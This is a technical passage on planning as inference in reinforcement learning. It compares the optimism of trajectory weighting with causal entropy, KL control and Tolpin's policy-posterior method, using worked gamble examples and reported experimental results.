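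The correction makes the score achievable, but the score is an exponential utility, not an expected reward. In the gamble example, always gambling has an exponential utility of exactly 2.756 under the true odds, while no policy has one of 2.916. Getting from exponential utility to expected reward also requires either fixing the transitions or letting λ go to zero, and an engineer who implements the correction should check that the program does one of these.

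Nuijten and colleagues report that their full method did better on three grid worlds than versions that left out either this correction or the information-seeking terms. This result supports using the correction, but a method can improve on marginal inference even if it still leaves the transitions free to change.

Another of their terms rewards transition entropy. When the agent knows the odds and sees every outcome, the terms for gathering information vanish, but this one remains. With the transitions fixed, the gamble would be worth 0.5 + 0.325 = 0.825, still less than the safe payment. If the gamble were a draw from an urn of ten distinguishable balls, it would be worth 2.80, and the agent would always take it. The method therefore has the same weakness as joint entropy when a problem is described in fine detail.

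### Little chance, or low stakes

Trajectory weighting is easiest to justify when dynamics are deterministic, because it then agrees with causal entropy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning, marginal MAP and MAP have the same score in this case. When dynamics are close to deterministic, they suggest choosing among kinds of inference by how well one can approximate each.

That advice needs a condition on the rewards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 20 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. The randomness of its outcome is about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The action's expected reward is 0.02, but trajectory weighting gives it a value of 13.1.

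A safer rule is that trajectory weighting is nearly harmless when the values of the possible next states differ by much less than the temperature α. If they differ by at most Δ, Hoeffding's lemma limits the overvaluation from one chance event to Δ²/(8α). At temperature 1, a spread of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.00125, whatever the odds. A spread of 5 gives a limit of 3.125, and the actual error in the gamble example is 2.256. Over an episode, the error is at most the sum of the limits for each step.

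### Paying for better odds

Some agents can influence what happens after they act. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2006 that inference can solve a class of control problems of this kind, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* traces the field called KL control to that work. In Todorov's setting, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state instead of choosing from a list of actions. It is penalized by the KL divergence of those probabilities from the ones that would apply if it did nothing.

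If a player in the gamble example could improve the odds through effort at this cost, the log-mean-exp value of 2.756 would be exactly right. A causal model that treated the odds as fixed would undervalue the gamble at 0.5.

This assumption also makes the calculation easier. If z(s) stands for exp V(s), the backup becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)) · Σ_s' P(s'|s) z(s'),

which is linear in z. One can therefore find all the values with ordinary linear algebra, without taking a maximum at any state.

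The cost has to have the right form, though. In the earlier example, a vehicle steers towards the centre of its lane before a gust of wind with variance σ², and trajectory weighting makes it reduce its distance s from the centre by only s/(2 + σ²). This would be the best correction if the vehicle also had a side thruster that could push against the gust at a cost of u²/(2σ²) for a push of size u, which is the KL divergence for shifting the wind's mean by u. With a variance of 8, steering would correct a tenth of the distance and the thruster eight tenths. But under this formula, the same push has a lower cost when the wind's variance is higher, which is not true of most engines. Hilbert Kappen's path-integral control uses a similar link between noise and the cost of control. The link is plausible when the control and the noise act through the same channel, and a modeller should justify it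 for the system in question.

### Seeking risk on purpose

An engineer may also want an agent that seeks risk, for example when they run a search twenty times and keep only the best result. Taking the safe payment every time gives a best result of 1. Gambling every time gives at least one win with probability 0.88, so the best result averages 4.39. Gambling is therefore sensible over the twenty runs, even though it looks reckless in a single episode.

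Exponential utility is one way to express such a preference, and separate values of α and λ make it easier to control. The engineer can keep λ at 0.1, where the gamble is worth 0.63, and lower α as far as necessary without making the agent seek more risk. Trajectory weighting does not allow this. In the search example, maximising the expected best of twenty results would be better still, because that is the actual aim.

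### Asking what happened

We can also use trajectory weighting to answer questions about the past. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin to decide between the gamble and the safe payment. About 500 take the safe payment, 50 gamble and win, and 450 gamble and lose. A magazine interviews some of them, choosing each person with probability exp(reward − 5). It interviews all 50 winners, about 9 of the people who took the safe payment and about 3 of the losers. Of those interviewed, 85% gambled, and 94% of those gamblers won.

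Both figures match the reward-weighted trajectory distribution. They correctly describe how the people in the magazine got there, but they don't help a reader decide whether to gamble.

The answer depends on how success is defined. If the magazine interviewed everyone who received at least 1, it would include 500 people who took the safe payment and 50 winners, so 9% of them would have gambled. The answer also depends on what people usually do. If they gambled 37.75% of the time instead of half, the share of gamblers under the original selection would fall from 85% to 78%. A historian or an accident investigator who uses this method therefore needs a realistic selection rule and a realistic estimate of people's habits, which the convenient defaults of an exponential and a coin toss may not provide.

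### Inferring a policy instead of a trajectory

Tolpin still frames the problem as inference, but infers a whole deterministic policy π, which fixes one action for every state. Each policy gets a probability proportional to exp J(π), where J(π) is its expected return under the true dynamics. The method averages over chance before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome cannot add more to a policy's weight than its probability justifies. In each state, the agent then takes each action with probability equal to the total probability of the policies that choose it there.

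With a single choice, a softmax over the expected returns of deterministic policies gives the same answer as causal entropy. In the gamble example, the expected return is 0.5 for gambling and 1 for not gambling, so the softmax gives a gambling probability of 0.378. Tolpin shows that the two methods agree in one-step problems with any number of actions, even when rewards are random.

Causal entropy and the policy posterior differ when the agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, an agent can take a reward of 1 or wait, and waiting gives it an even chance of facing the same choice again. Causal entropy gives a probability of 0.55 for taking the reward. The policy posterior gives 0.73, however likely the agent is to return. Under the posterior, the policy is drawn once, before the episode, and a policy that waits once must wait every time, so returning brings no new choice and no extra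 entropy. Causal entropy, by contrast, includes the entropy of a new draw at every step.

The same feature keeps worthless options from making an action more likely. When losing the gamble leads to a choice between two buttons that pay nothing, causal entropy raises the probability of gambling to 0.531, while the policy posterior leaves it at 0.378. The second button doubles the number of policies that gamble, but it also doubles the number that take the safe payment, because a policy specifies an action even for states it never reaches.

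This is a drawback in states that the agent seldom reaches. Suppose that one episode in a hundred leads to an emergency, whatever the agent does, and that the agent must then press one of two buttons, with rewards of 0 and −5. The wrong button lowers a policy's expected return by only 0.05, so an agent following the policy posterior presses it in 49% of emergencies. Under causal entropy, the agent presses it in 0.7% of them, because causal entropy weights the choice by the return from the emergency onwards. Recomputing the policy posterior whenever such a state arises would also give 0.7%, but would take more computation.

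### Tolpin's experiments

Most problems have too many policies to list, so Tolpin trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. The training uses groups of ten simulated agents, called particles, and gives more weight to particles that earn more reward. If each particle's random outcomes were drawn independently, this weighting could reintroduce optimism, because a particle that avoided a hazard by luck would outweigh one that took the same action and hit it. Tolpin therefore makes particles share random outcomes, so that two particles that take the same action in the same state, on the same visit, reach the same next state.

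In an experiment on a slippery grid, a move went in the intended direction only half the time. The reward was 5 for reaching the goal and −5 for entering a swamp beside the shortest path. The learned policy mostly stepped away from the swamp first when random outcomes were shared, but often took the shortest path and risked slipping in when they were separate.

The other experiments compare the method with soft actor-critic, which optimises expected reward plus causal entropy. On a grid, soft actor-critic sometimes moved towards the walls, where the choice of action mattered less and randomness was cheap. The policy posterior avoided this, since a policy that walks into a wall keeps doing so. In blackjack, the best possible average return is −0.06, and the results depended on the ratio of reward to temperature:

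| Reward relative to temperature | Policy posterior | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| 100 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

In Triangle Tireworld, an agent drives towards a goal and may get a flat tyre, which strands it unless it has picked up a spare. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and getting stranded gives −10. On one of the harder maps, the policy posterior earned −4.51 on average with these rewards and −1.64 when it was trained with all rewards divided by five. Soft actor-critic also did worse when reward mattered more relative to entropy, falling from −1.90 at temperature 1 to −7.25 at temperature 0.2. If computed exactly, both methods should get closer to the best return as rewards grow, so the drop probably comes from training difficulties.

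A third problem, in which a student chooses courses and may fail them, gave mixed results. The policy posterior earned −65.3 against −48.6 for soft actor-critic on the easiest version and −98.5 against −106.7 on the next. Its returns also varied more. On the easiest version, its worst 5% of episodes fell below −141, compared with −84 for soft actor-critic. Tolpin does not present the method as a better way to earn reward, and the results would not support that claim. The experiments did not compare the method with trajectory weighting, so the case against optimism rests on the formula, which averages over chance first, and on the grid where shared luck kept the agent away from the swamp.

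### Optimism about unknown odds

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the dynamics. When it has to learn them, some optimism can be useful, because an agent that never tries an action never learns that action's effects. Nuijten and colleagues point to research that treats exploration as inference about unknown values, which is separate from their own work on unknown features of the environment.

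The benefit depends on whether the agent learns anything from a trial. Suppose it chooses between the safe payment and the gamble ten times. If each gamble wins independently with probability 0.1, gambling once and then playing safe earns 9.5 on average, less than the 10 from always playing safe. Now suppose the gamble has a 0.1 probability of always winning and otherwise never wins. After gambling once, the agent knows which is true and can repeat the better action, so its average total is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1.

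An ordinary risk-neutral calculation already justifies the trial in the second case, if it includes the value of what the agent will learn. An agent that cannot do this calculation can add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and reduce the bonus as evidence accumulates. The log-mean-exp backup makes no such reduction, so it gives the gamble a value of 2.756 even after a million trials have confirmed that the chance of winning is 10%.
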